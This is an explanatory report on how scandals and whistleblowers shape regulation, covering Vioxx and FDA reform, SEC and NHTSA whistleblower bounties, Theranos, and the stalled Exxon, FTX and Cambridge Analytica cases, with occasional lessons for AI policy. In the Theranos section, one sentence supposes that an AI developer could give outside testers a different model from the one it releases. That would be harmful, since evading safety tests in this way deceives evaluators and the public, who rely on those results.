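Seven weeks after the withdrawal, the Senate Finance Committee heard from David Graham, who had worked on drug safety at the FDA for 20 years. Graham had led a study of 1.39 million patients' records with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that the patients included 26,748 people who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took Celebrex, a competing drug. Compared with Celebrex, the usual doses of Vioxx carried about 1.5 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and the high dose carried 3.7 times the risk.

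Researchers can use such ratios to estimate how many people were harmed if they also estimate how many heart attacks the users would have had anyway. If that number is 1,000, a ratio of 1.5 means 500 extra heart attacks and a ratio of 2 means 1,000, so the result depends heavily on which ratio they choose. With the Kaiser ratios, Graham's team estimated nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) called that figure extremely conservative and preferred the ratios from Merck's own trials, which gave 88,000 to 139,000 cases. He thought 30–40% of those people had probably died, and compared the toll to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years.

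Kweder answered that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model, and that equal numbers of patients had died in the two VIGOR groups. She was right that the total depended on assumptions. For example, the VIGOR ratio would be too high if naproxen gave even slight protection against heart attacks. But researchers have to use a model, since nobody can tell which of a million heart attacks a drug caused, and VIGOR was too small to reliably detect a difference in deaths. The Lancet published the Kaiser study in January 2005 with almost the same range. Tens of thousands of extra cases is a reasonable conclusion, but nobody knows the exact number.

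Graham and his superiors also disagreed about how they had treated him. He had planned to tell a conference in August 2004 that nobody should take high-dose Vioxx. Graham testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting the study. He also said that a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug. The FDA's written account, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (Kweder, 2004), described the managers' comments as ordinary scientific review. Kweder wrote that the label already advised against long-term use of the high dose and that Graham had revised his conclusions "voluntarily".

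The agency's claim of ordinary review looked weaker within a week of the hearing. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* relayed a Washington Post report that FDA managers had made anonymous calls to a whistleblower-protection group to discredit Graham. He kept his job. He had a powerful ally in Charles Grassley, the committee's Republican chairman, who had warned the FDA at the hearing that he took the protection of government witnesses very seriously.

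Graham blamed the way the FDA was organised. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, so acting could mean admitting a mistake. His own Office of Drug Safety could only advise. Kweder said the system worked very well, but that she did not object to an independent safety office.

### From the hearing to the fee bill

The Finance Committee could investigate because it oversees the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and Medicare alone had spent more than $1 billion on Vioxx. But a different committee wrote the laws governing the FDA. In 2005 Grassley and Senator Christopher Dodd, a Democrat, introduced two bills, one to create an independent centre for drug safety and the other to set up a compulsory register of clinical trials. Neither reached a vote.

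The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, to study its safety system. Graham told the senators not to expect "anything meaningful or effective" from the study, because earlier reviews had achieved little. But the institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (September 2006), recommended that Congress let the FDA order label changes and studies after approval, and require companies to publish trial results. Psaty helped write it. The leaders of the Senate health committee, Michael Enzi and Edward Kennedy, had introduced a bill to give the FDA similar powers a month earlier.

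They also had a deadline. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their applications, and in return the FDA has aimed to finish reviews by set dates. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and they were due to expire on 30 September 2007. Without them, the agency would have had to lay off many of its reviewers. The companies needed those reviewers to get new drugs approved, so they could not simply try to block the renewal bill. Enzi and Kennedy added their safety measures to it, and the Senate passed it by 93 votes to 1 on 9 May. Reforms on many other subjects can also be added to bills that Congress has to pass. For example, lawmakers have sought to add protection for AI whistleblowers to the annual defence bill.

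A dispute about Avandia, a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline, began twelve days after the Senate vote. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials and found 43% more heart attacks among patients who took it. They got much of their data from a website where the company had to post its trial results under a 2004 legal settlement with New York State, which showed how useful publishing results could be. Henry Waxman, by then chairman of the House oversight committee, held a hearing on the drug in June. Because the Senate had already voted, the dispute at most helped keep the safety measures in the final text. Later evidence was more reassuring, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on Avandia in 2013.

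The House passed the final bill by 405 votes to 7 on 19 September, the Senate approved it the next day, and President Bush signed it on 27 September. Some proposals failed despite the deadline. Grassley's attempt to give the safety office a share in decisions about drugs already on sale had lost by one vote in the Senate. Senators also dropped a provision that would have let the FDA ban consumer advertising of new drugs for up to two years. The law gave the FDA much more power over companies but left the conflict of interest that Graham had described largely in place.

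### What the 2007 Act added

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act gave the agency five main tools.

- **Studies after approval.** The FDA can require a company to investigate a serious risk, set a timetable and fine the company for missing it.
- **Label changes.** When the FDA tells a company about a new risk, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or object. They normally have another 30 days to discuss it, after which the FDA can order the change. The whole process should take about three months, compared with 22 for Vioxx.
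- **Risk-management plans.** The agency can make a company restrict how a dangerous drug is used, for instance by allowing only trained doctors to prescribe it or requiring regular blood tests. Before 2007 it mostly relied on voluntary plans.
- **Publication of trial results.** Companies and researchers must register most trials of drugs and devices on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and usually post the results within a year of completion. Phase 1 trials, the small early tests of a drug in people, are exempt.
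- **Active monitoring.** The FDA had to build a system for searching the records of at least 100 million patients by July 2012. It can use the system to look for patterns that individual doctors would miss, as Graham did with Kaiser's records.

These powers have not clearly made the FDA quicker to act. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a review of 560 drugs that found no significant change in the overall time from approval to the first safety action, although some types of action came earlier. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the Act's effect from that of other changes, such as the FDA now approving drugs on less evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 approvals have most often relied on a single study.

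When a drug is approved on less evidence, the studies done after approval matter more, and many of them are late. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) gives the example of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 on condition that the manufacturer ran a safety study of 300 patients. By late 2025 the study had enrolled 21. The FDA has identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug, and in April 2026 it proposed withdrawing approval. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reports that companies had completed the required studies for nearly nine in ten drugs. But a study that finishes years late still counts as complete, and patients take the drug in the meantime.

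### Trials without results

The detailed rules on the duty to publish took effect only in January 2017, more than nine years after the Act, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

Compliance is still poor. The FDA (2026) found no results on the website for 29.6% of the studies that were very likely to need them. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the agency did not say what period this covered, so the figure can't show whether compliance is improving. Late reporting is common too. Kaplan found that results from studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took longer to post, on average, than the one year allowed.

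If a company ignores a formal notice for more than 30 days, the FDA can fine it up to $10,000 for each further day, or more than $3 million over a year. But McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026) counts only 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. On 30 March 2026 the agency tried a gentler approach and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering more than 3,000 trials.

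The few formal notices seem to have worked. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists a follow-up letter for each of the six notices dated 2021 to 2024. UAEM, which campaigns for wider access to medicines, says notices have been highly successful in getting results posted, and it petitioned the FDA to issue more of them and impose fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines, saying enforcement was at its discretion. The FDA sent two more noncompliance letters in October 2026, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

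Researchers must register a clinical trial near its start, so outsiders can at least see which results are missing. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, uses the register to list sponsors whose results are overdue and estimate the fines the government could have imposed. Frontier AI developers do not have to register each safety test before they run it, so outsiders could not make a similar list of the results developers have left out.

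## Paying insiders to report

A powerful senator supported David Graham when he criticised the FDA over Vioxx. Most whistleblowers have no such support and depend on anti-retaliation protection, which did little for the employees who complained under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Even when that protection works, it mostly restores what the employee had before speaking up. In 2010 Congress added a reason to take the risk by promising some whistleblowers a share of the money the government collects.

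A scheme that pays insiders to report wrongdoing is called a bounty programme. The idea dates back at least to the False Claims Act of 1863, which lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers, now usually 15–30%. But the Act covers only fraud against the government, and most defrauded investors are private.

### Harry Markopolos and Bernard Madoff

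Bernard Madoff, a prominent Wall Street figure, confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, had been warning the SEC about him since 2000, and later described those warnings at a congressional hearing (House Financial Services Committee, *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures*, 2009). He said he needed only four hours to work out that something was wrong (The Washington Times, 2009). He also said the SEC could have stopped the fraud in 2000 "at under $7 billion" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House’s Madoff probe*). By the time Madoff confessed, investors stood to lose as much as $50 billion.

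Markopolos sent the SEC versions of his complaint in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. For example, Madoff's returns were impossibly steady, and he claimed to trade an unrealistic number of options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price).

The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, later investigated why nobody had acted. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he counted six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992, which led to three examinations and two investigations. Staff could have exposed Madoff by asking an independent organisation, such as the one that keeps records of share ownership, whether his trades had taken place, but they never completed that check. One team drafted a letter requesting trading data but did not send it, because reviewing the answer would take too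 long. Another learned that Madoff held no options on a date when he should have had some, but took no further steps. Madoff then told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, which helped him raise more money.

The SEC already had a bounty programme, but it covered only insider trading, meaning trading on confidential information, and paid at most 10% of the penalty. *Assessment of the SEC's Bounty Program* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2010) found that it had paid five people a total of $159,537 since 1989. Markopolos noted in his 2005 complaint that he would get nothing if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which he thought highly likely. He might earn a reward if Madoff was instead secretly trading ahead of customers' orders, but he thought that unlikely.

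Mary Schapiro, the SEC's new chairman, told a House subcommittee in March 2009 that a whistleblower's main reward was "the good feeling you get of having done something important". The agency sent Congress a proposal to pay for tips about any serious breach of securities law, and a congressman introduced it that October as part of a larger bill. In September, Markopolos (2009) had recommended similar payments to the Senate, along with a special SEC office for whistleblowers. Congress included both the payments and the office in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010.

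Madoff's fraud is a strange argument for bounties, though, because Markopolos reported it repeatedly without being paid, and the SEC's staff turned down his offers of more evidence. Paying him would not have made them read his complaint properly. The new office addressed that problem more directly. Madoff's own employees are a better argument for bounties. A jury later convicted five of them of helping him, and apparently none had gone to the authorities.

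### From a tip to an award

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions for an award. In order, they work like this:

1. **A voluntary tip.** The whistleblower must contact the SEC before it, or certain other authorities, asks them about the subject. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip.
2. **Original information.** The tip must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis. An outsider can qualify, as Markopolos would have done, but someone who merely forwards a newspaper article can't.
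3. **An investigation that uses the tip.** The information must help the SEC win its case. A correct tip earns nothing if the enforcement staff never saw it or used other evidence.
4. **Sanctions above $1 million.** These can include repaid profits and interest as well as fines. A case that ends in an order for exactly $1 million pays nothing.
5. **An award of 10–30%.** The percentage applies to the money the government collects, and all the whistleblowers in a case share it.

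If a company pays a $50 million penalty in full, the whistleblower receives between $5 million and $15 million. If the company goes bankrupt after paying $20 million, the range falls to $2–6 million, and if it pays nothing, the whistleblower receives nothing. For example, in September 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had identified witnesses and helped staff draft subpoenas, but the agency had collected no money from which to calculate a payment.

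When the largest possible award would be $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, unless the whistleblower did something wrong or gave little help. Above that, as in the $50 million example, it considers how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It can pay less to someone who took part in the fraud or waited too long to report it. The awards come from a fund that the SEC fills with money collected from sanctions, so Congress doesn't have to vote for the money each year.

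### Tips and awards

Annual payments vary widely because a few large cases account for much of the money. One whistleblower received $279 million in 2023. The figures for the last three fiscal years, which end in September, come from the SEC, the law firm Outten & Golden (2026), and Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total | Average |
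|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

Smoak, whose firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier, even though awards recovered in 2026. Some of the earlier fall in awards may reflect which cases reached the end of the process. The SEC also lost 17% of its staff during fiscal 2025, according to Outten & Golden.

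The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of them, leaving about 15,000 from everyone else. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. A rising number of tips is therefore poor evidence that a bounty programme works unless somebody checks who is sending them.

### A bounty for car safety

Congress extended the idea to cars after two scandals in which companies had known about a deadly defect for years. General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014 because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbags that could explode and spray the driver with metal fragments, and later pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data.

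An internal inquiry at General Motors found that one employee who worked on the stalling problem had been reluctant to press safety concerns because he believed the company had pushed his predecessor out of the job for doing so. A bounty can reduce the financial harm of losing a job, though it can't remove that fear.

The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act became law in December 2015 as part of a must-pass bill to fund roads. It lets NHTSA, the car safety regulator, pay employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers for information about serious defects or failures to report them. As at the SEC, sanctions must exceed $1 million and awards are 10–30% of the money collected. Outsiders, such as Ralph Nader, can't claim awards.

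NHTSA made its first award in November 2021, to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. In 2016 Kim had flown to Washington with internal documents showing that the company was not properly dealing with engines that could seize up or catch fire. Hyundai dismissed him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million over late recalls of 1.6 million vehicles. Of this, they had to pay only $81 million in cash and spend some of the rest on safety improvements. NHTSA would collect the remainder only if they broke the agreement. Kim received the maximum 30% of the cash, a little over $24 million.

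That is a large sum, but Kim waited five years for it without knowing whether he would get it. NHTSA had still not finished the programme's detailed rules. Congress had wanted them within 18 months of the Act, but NHTSA did not issue them until December 2024. An employee with a mortgage may need help long before a bounty is paid.

### Does money bring out better information?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases mostly from shareholder lawsuits and excluded weak claims. Employees first brought 17% of the cases to light, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%.

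In 82% of the cases where the researchers could identify the employee, that person said the company had responded to their report by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their job.

To see whether money mattered, the researchers compared health care with other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees there can often claim a share under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. This large gap suggests that rewards help, but health care also differs in other ways, such as having many professionals trained to recognise a false bill. The study also includes only frauds that came to light.

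Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used a stronger design in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They studied False Claims Act lawsuits after federal appeals court decisions raised whistleblowers' likely rewards in some parts of the country but not others. Where rewards rose, people filed more lawsuits, and more of the cases ended in settlements. The Justice Department also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases. These results suggest that the money did not mainly attract opportunists, since that should have lowered the share of successful cases.

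This is the best available answer to the objection that bounties produce weak tips, but it applies less well to the SEC. A False Claims Act whistleblower needs a lawyer, who is usually paid only if the case succeeds and so has a reason to turn away weak cases. Anyone can fill in the SEC's form for free. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in fiscal 2025. But staff still have to read the tips, and the Madoff complaints show that inexperienced staff can mishandle a good one.

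### Waiting for a bigger fraud

A percentage reward could also encourage an employee to delay reporting. If a fraud doubles in size over a year and the penalty doubles with it, so does the award. Waiting is risky, because a colleague may report first and leave the employee with no original information to offer. The SEC also cut eight awards in fiscal 2025 for unreasonable delay. Delay may still be common, since the SEC can penalise only people who eventually come forward.

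### Going to the regulator first

Companies' strongest objection to bounties was that employees would bypass internal complaint systems, which can often fix a problem faster than an investigation can. The SEC does not require employees to report internally, but it may pay them more if they do. If they then go to the SEC within 120 days, it treats their tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. In the late 2010s the SEC said that about four in five of the insiders who won awards had raised their concerns at work first. That figure leaves out insiders whose tips failed, but it makes widespread bypassing seem unlikely.

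The vehicle safety law is stricter. An employee whose company has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation must normally use it before claiming a bounty. NHTSA can make exceptions, including for someone who reasonably expected retaliation.

Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation protection gives employees the opposite incentive. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), Paul Somers, a vice-president, said his employer had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior managers. He had not told the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. An employee who tells only the company must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which sets a 180-day deadline for complaints, whereas Dodd-Frank allows at least three years to sue and awards double the lost pay. A well-advised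 employee will therefore report to the SEC before telling the company, or at the same time, which weakens the internal channels that businesses had wanted to protect.

### No penalty, no bounty

Bounties depend on how much a regulator collects. The SEC (2026) reported obtaining orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with a record $8.2 billion in 2024, although more than half of the 2024 total came from one bankrupt cryptocurrency company. Because bounties come after penalties, the drop in 2026 could mean smaller bounties for several years.

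A bounty also depends on someone having broken a law. When Merrell Williams smuggled out the tobacco papers, the FDA had no cigarette rules for Brown & Williamson to violate. Frances Haugen's lawyers had to base their SEC complaints on the claim that investors had been misled, rather than on harm to teenagers. Beri and Baker propose paying AI whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting sanction, as the SEC does. But suppose an employee reveals that a frontier AI developer released a model after it failed a safety test. If no law required the company to run the test, act on the result or disclose it, and the company had not deceived its investors or customers, there would be no penalty to share.

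## How exposures stall

Theranos, the blood-testing company, broke several laws. After The Wall Street Journal exposed the company, inspectors revoked its laboratory's certificate and juries convicted its two leaders of fraud. But more than ten years after the Journal's first story, most laboratories can still sell tests they design themselves without first showing the FDA that the tests work.

### What the Journal found

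Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003, and by 2015 investors valued it at $9 billion. In October 2015, *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015) reported that the company sold more than 240 tests but at the end of 2014 was using its own machine, the Edison, for only 15 of them. The Edison was designed to test a few drops of blood. Theranos ran about 60 other tests on conventional machines, after diluting tiny samples to get enough liquid. For about 130 more, it drew blood from the arm with a needle and used conventional machines, as other laboratories did.

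Theranos disputed the figure of 15 but would not give another, citing trade secrets. The true number was probably lower. Theranos only ever ran 12 tests on the Edison, according to the appeals court's ruling in the criminal case, *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025).

The story also described how Theranos got around a government check. Several times a year, approved organisations send every laboratory samples to analyse, and a laboratory passes if its results are close to the average for similar laboratories. Federal rules require staff to handle these samples exactly as they handle patients' blood. In early 2014 Theranos staff tested some of them on both the Edison and conventional machines, and got different results for vitamin D, prostate cancer and two thyroid hormones. Former employees said the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, told them to report only the conventional results, although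 Theranos was using the Edison for the same tests on patients. The company replied that its technology was too unusual to compare with other laboratories' machines.

A New York official who read an anonymous employee's description of this practice called it "a form of PT [proficiency testing] cheating". An AI developer could similarly give outside testers a different version of a model from the one it releases.

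### Inspectors and prosecutors

In 2014, New York passed the employee's complaint to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that inspects laboratories. CMS inspectors arrived unannounced in late 2015. They found that Theranos did not meet five of the main conditions for running a laboratory, and that problems with its blood-cell and clotting tests put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

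Theranos sent a long reply, which CMS rejected in March 2016. According to the agency's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), the company cited exhibits it had not enclosed and promised quarterly audits without explaining how it would do them. It also submitted a different plan for validating its tests from the one it had shown the inspectors, allowing repeated measurements of a sample to vary by up to 20% instead of 15%.

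In July 2016 Theranos announced that CMS was revoking its laboratory's certificate, fining the company and barring its owners from running a laboratory for at least two years. By then the company had withdrawn two years of Edison results, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*.

A grand jury indicted Holmes and Balwani in June 2018. Both had told investors things that were easy to disprove. One investor testified that they claimed $200 million in revenue from the Defense Department, although Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013. Holmes admitted putting Pfizer's logo on a report that praised the technology and that Pfizer had not approved.

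The jury convicted Holmes of conspiracy and of defrauding three investors, could not agree about three others, and acquitted her of every remaining charge that involved patients. A separate jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients. Holmes was sentenced to 135 months and Balwani to 155, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. v. Elizabeth Holmes, et al*. The court also ordered them to repay $452 million, based on what investors had put in. ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) reported in January that Holmes had asked the president to shorten her sentence. She can move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid's *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026).

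These penalties were severe, but they applied only to one company and two people, and did not change what other laboratories had to prove before selling a new test.

### Tests the FDA did not review

A company must satisfy the FDA before it sells testing machines it makes to laboratories. Theranos never sold its Edison machine and used it only in its own laboratory, so its tests counted as laboratory-developed tests, which the FDA had largely left alone since Congress gave it power over medical devices in 1976. Hospitals then mostly made such tests by hand for their own patients, but by the 2010s large companies were selling them nationwide.

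The FDA had some power over Theranos. G2 Intelligence reported that the agency classed the company's tiny blood-collection tube as a medical device. Theranos had also volunteered more than 120 of its tests for review, and in July 2015 it announced that the FDA had cleared the first, a test for herpes.

CMS inspects laboratories under a separate law, passed in 1988. It checks whether staff are qualified and measure accurately, but it does not check a test's clinical validity, meaning whether the result reliably indicates anything about the patient's health. A laboratory could measure a protein accurately and sell the result as a sign of cancer even if the protein had nothing to do with cancer.

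Before the scandal, the FDA had proposed to close this gap. In *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, Papagiannopoulos describes a 2014 draft policy that would have phased in FDA review over nine years. In 2016, the same year CMS punished Theranos, the House Appropriations Committee told the FDA to stop work on the policy and wait for Congress to pass a law. The agency shelved the policy in January 2017.

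A shocking story and a drafted remedy were therefore not enough. One likely reason is that the remedy would mainly have burdened laboratories other than Theranos, which was collapsing. Those laboratories included the Mayo Clinic and university hospitals, which could fairly say they had done nothing wrong.

Congress was supposed to pass the VALID Act, first introduced in 2020, which would have created a new system of FDA review for these tests. A rival bill, the VITAL Act, would have left them entirely to CMS. In 2022 a Senate committee added the VALID Act to the bill renewing the FDA's fees, but Congress renewed the fees without it. The drug safety reforms of 2007 had passed as part of the same kind of must-pass bill.

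### The 2024 rule and the court

According to the National Law Review, the FDA decided to act alone after the VALID Act failed in 2022. In May 2024 it issued a rule that treated laboratories' own tests as medical devices. Laboratories would have had to start reporting problems in the first year, and in the third year the FDA would have begun reviewing tests before they were sold. The agency estimated that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost the laboratories more than $1 billion a year. The FDA planned to exempt many existing tests from most of the requirements.

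Consumer advocates welcomed the FDA's rule. CSPI's *FDA finalizes much-needed rule to regulate laboratory-developed tests* exaggerated in saying that these tests had escaped regulatory oversight for decades, since CMS had been inspecting the laboratories. The laboratories' trade association sued within weeks.

On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of a federal court in Texas, struck down the whole rule, writing that the FDA had "no authority" to extend its reach (quoted by Axios, 2025). He reasoned that a device is a physical object, whereas a laboratory test is a service that uses objects. A radiologist who reads an X-ray depends on a machine that the FDA regulates, but the reading is not itself a device. Jordan also thought that Congress would have had little reason to pass the 1988 laboratory law if the FDA could already regulate laboratory tests as devices.

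The timing may have hurt the FDA. In June 2024, a month after the agency issued the rule, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Papagiannopoulos thinks the rule might have survived under the old approach.

The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally withdrew the rule in September 2025. As of March 2026, no federal agency checked the clinical validity of most laboratory-developed tests, and the FDA could not realistically try again without a new law. In 2000, the Supreme Court had left the agency in much the same position on cigarettes, and Congress took nine years to pass a law.

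### Exxon, FTX and Cambridge Analytica

In 2015 Inside Climate News, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been modelling global warming since the late 1970s and had briefed senior managers. The company then spent decades casting doubt on climate science. The story looked a lot like the tobacco papers, but the political scientists Culpepper and Lee write in *Billionaire Backlash* (2026) that it "sank without leaving a visible trace on American climate policy" (quoted in Prospect's *A right good scandal*, 2026).

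Culpepper and Lee argue that most Americans had already made up their minds about climate policy, largely along party lines. In 2023 they surveyed 36,000 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and found that Americans were unusually sure they understood climate, though their views on it were not unusual. The survey came eight years after the Exxon story, so it is only indirect evidence of how people reacted. Congress's reaction is clearer. In July 2016 the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee subpoenaed environmental groups and the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts, who were investigating Exxon, but he did not subpoena the company.

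Fewer people had fixed opinions when the FTX scandal broke, because most Americans knew little about cryptocurrency. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, went bankrupt in November 2022 owing customers and other creditors billions of dollars. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. A jury convicted him of fraud a year after the bankruptcy, and he received a 25-year sentence.

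A few months after the collapse, Culpepper, Lee and a colleague asked Americans what had caused it. Prospect reports that 31% of Democrats blamed weak regulation, compared with 14% of Republicans, while 41% of Republicans blamed the executives' morals, compared with 18% of Democrats. Answers also varied with where people had first heard the news. Among Democrats who had heard it from a left-leaning source, 42% blamed weak regulation, compared with 12% of Republicans who had heard it from a right-leaning source. Among people on the right who had heard it from a left-leaning source, 26% blamed weak regulation.

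These figures show that the two parties had no shared account of what went wrong, but they can't prove that the coverage changed anyone's mind, because people choose their own news. Voters who think one dishonest man caused a disaster have little reason to demand new rules once he is in prison. The first major cryptocurrency law Congress passed, in July 2025, covered stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) but not exchanges like FTX.

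Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data angered both Democrats and Republicans in 2018. The following year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, fined Facebook $5 billion. It could do so because Facebook had broken a privacy order it had agreed to in 2012. Most other companies were under no such order, so the FTC generally could not fine them for a similar first offence.

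Members of both parties said they wanted a general privacy law, but they disagreed about whether it should displace state privacy laws (preemption) and whether individuals could sue companies that broke it. In July 2022 a House committee approved a compromise by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it, partly because Californians feared that it would weaken the privacy law their state had passed three months after the Cambridge Analytica story.

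The European Union was already considering a general privacy law when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in June 2013, so lawmakers there had a single text to support. Prospect recounts that the draft was struggling under more than 3,000 amendments until the leaks revived it.

### Early signs of a stall

In each of these cases, there was a sign of trouble well before the exposure had clearly failed to produce a law.

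| How it stalled | Example | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Existing enforcement closes the case | Theranos | The charges and penalties concern one company's conduct, and nobody in power is promoting a rule for its competitors |
| Reversal in court | The FDA's 2024 rule | The agency relies on an old law after Congress has refused to pass a new one |
| Partisan interpretation | Exxon | Lawmakers from one party investigate the accusers |
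| Blame settles on an individual | FTX | Coverage and hearings focus on the founder's character |
| No agreed remedy | Cambridge Analytica | Both parties call for a law, but their bills keep failing over the same clauses |

An especially clear sign of a reversal in court came in 2020, when lawyers at the FDA's parent department wrote a memo questioning whether the agency could regulate these tests as devices. The laboratories later used the memo in their lawsuit.

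None of these signs is conclusive, and they are easier to spot in hindsight. Congress still passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after a jury convicted Arthur Andersen. A scandal can also stall in more than one way at once. Partisan interpretation and the focus on Bankman-Fried both helped stall the FTX scandal, and they reinforced each other because he was a Democratic donor. Culpepper and Lee are more hopeful. They told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that corporate scandals can often overcome the power of big business.

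### Was prosecution enough?

When an exposure leads to prosecution but no new law, that may be the right outcome. Fraud was already illegal, and the people responsible for Theranos and FTX went to prison for it. In *Crypto, FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried, SEC, CFTC, Banking Regulators and the Revolving Door*, Kelleher (2022) argues that cryptocurrency needed no special legislation because the real problem was that companies refused to obey long-standing rules. Kelleher runs Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, so this argument does not come only from companies that want to avoid regulation.

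Laboratory trade groups make a similar case. According to MedTech Dive, they say that CMS already regulates laboratories' tests successfully, and that FDA review would slow the development of new tests and force laboratories to offer fewer. Laboratories have developed useful tests, including ones for the BRCA mutations that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and a law written in anger at Theranos could have delayed tests like those.

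But prosecution comes late. Theranos began selling tests to the public in 2013, two years before the inspection that ended the business. One patient testified that Theranos had wrongly told her she had HIV, and another that she had received incorrect results about her pregnancy. Prosecutors must also prove that somebody meant to deceive, so they can't convict a laboratory of fraud if it honestly believes in a worthless test.

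Theranos is weaker evidence for FDA review than it first appears. Its main failure was inaccurate measurement, which CMS was already supposed to catch, and the rules already forbade the way it handled proficiency samples. A prompt inspection in 2014 might have stopped the company without any new law. FDA review would have had the advantage of happening before the first sale, without an employee having to complain. But the case for checking clinical validity rests mostly on other laboratories' tests.

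Whether existing law is enough depends partly on whether it lets anyone find the problem before it does damage. CMS had the power to inspect Theranos but was slow to use it, so faster enforcement was a reasonable answer. At FTX, taking customers' money was already illegal, but outsiders did not discover how much was missing until customers tried to withdraw it.

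## Judging whether the exposure caused the law

An exposure can create a law that would not otherwise exist, bring forward a law that was coming anyway, or change a few of that law's clauses. It can also lead to no law at all, as with the Theranos story, after which Congress never passed a law on laboratory tests. *The Jungle* was only part of the reason for the law that followed it, and Frances Haugen's disclosures did little to cause the EU's Digital Services Act, though people tend to assume that a scandal caused any law that came after it.

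Four questions help to tell these effects apart.

- What had somebody already drafted? If a bill contained the same duties before the story broke, the exposure did not supply them, though it may have got them passed. Romano's complaint that Sarbanes-Oxley revived old proposals is evidence of this kind.
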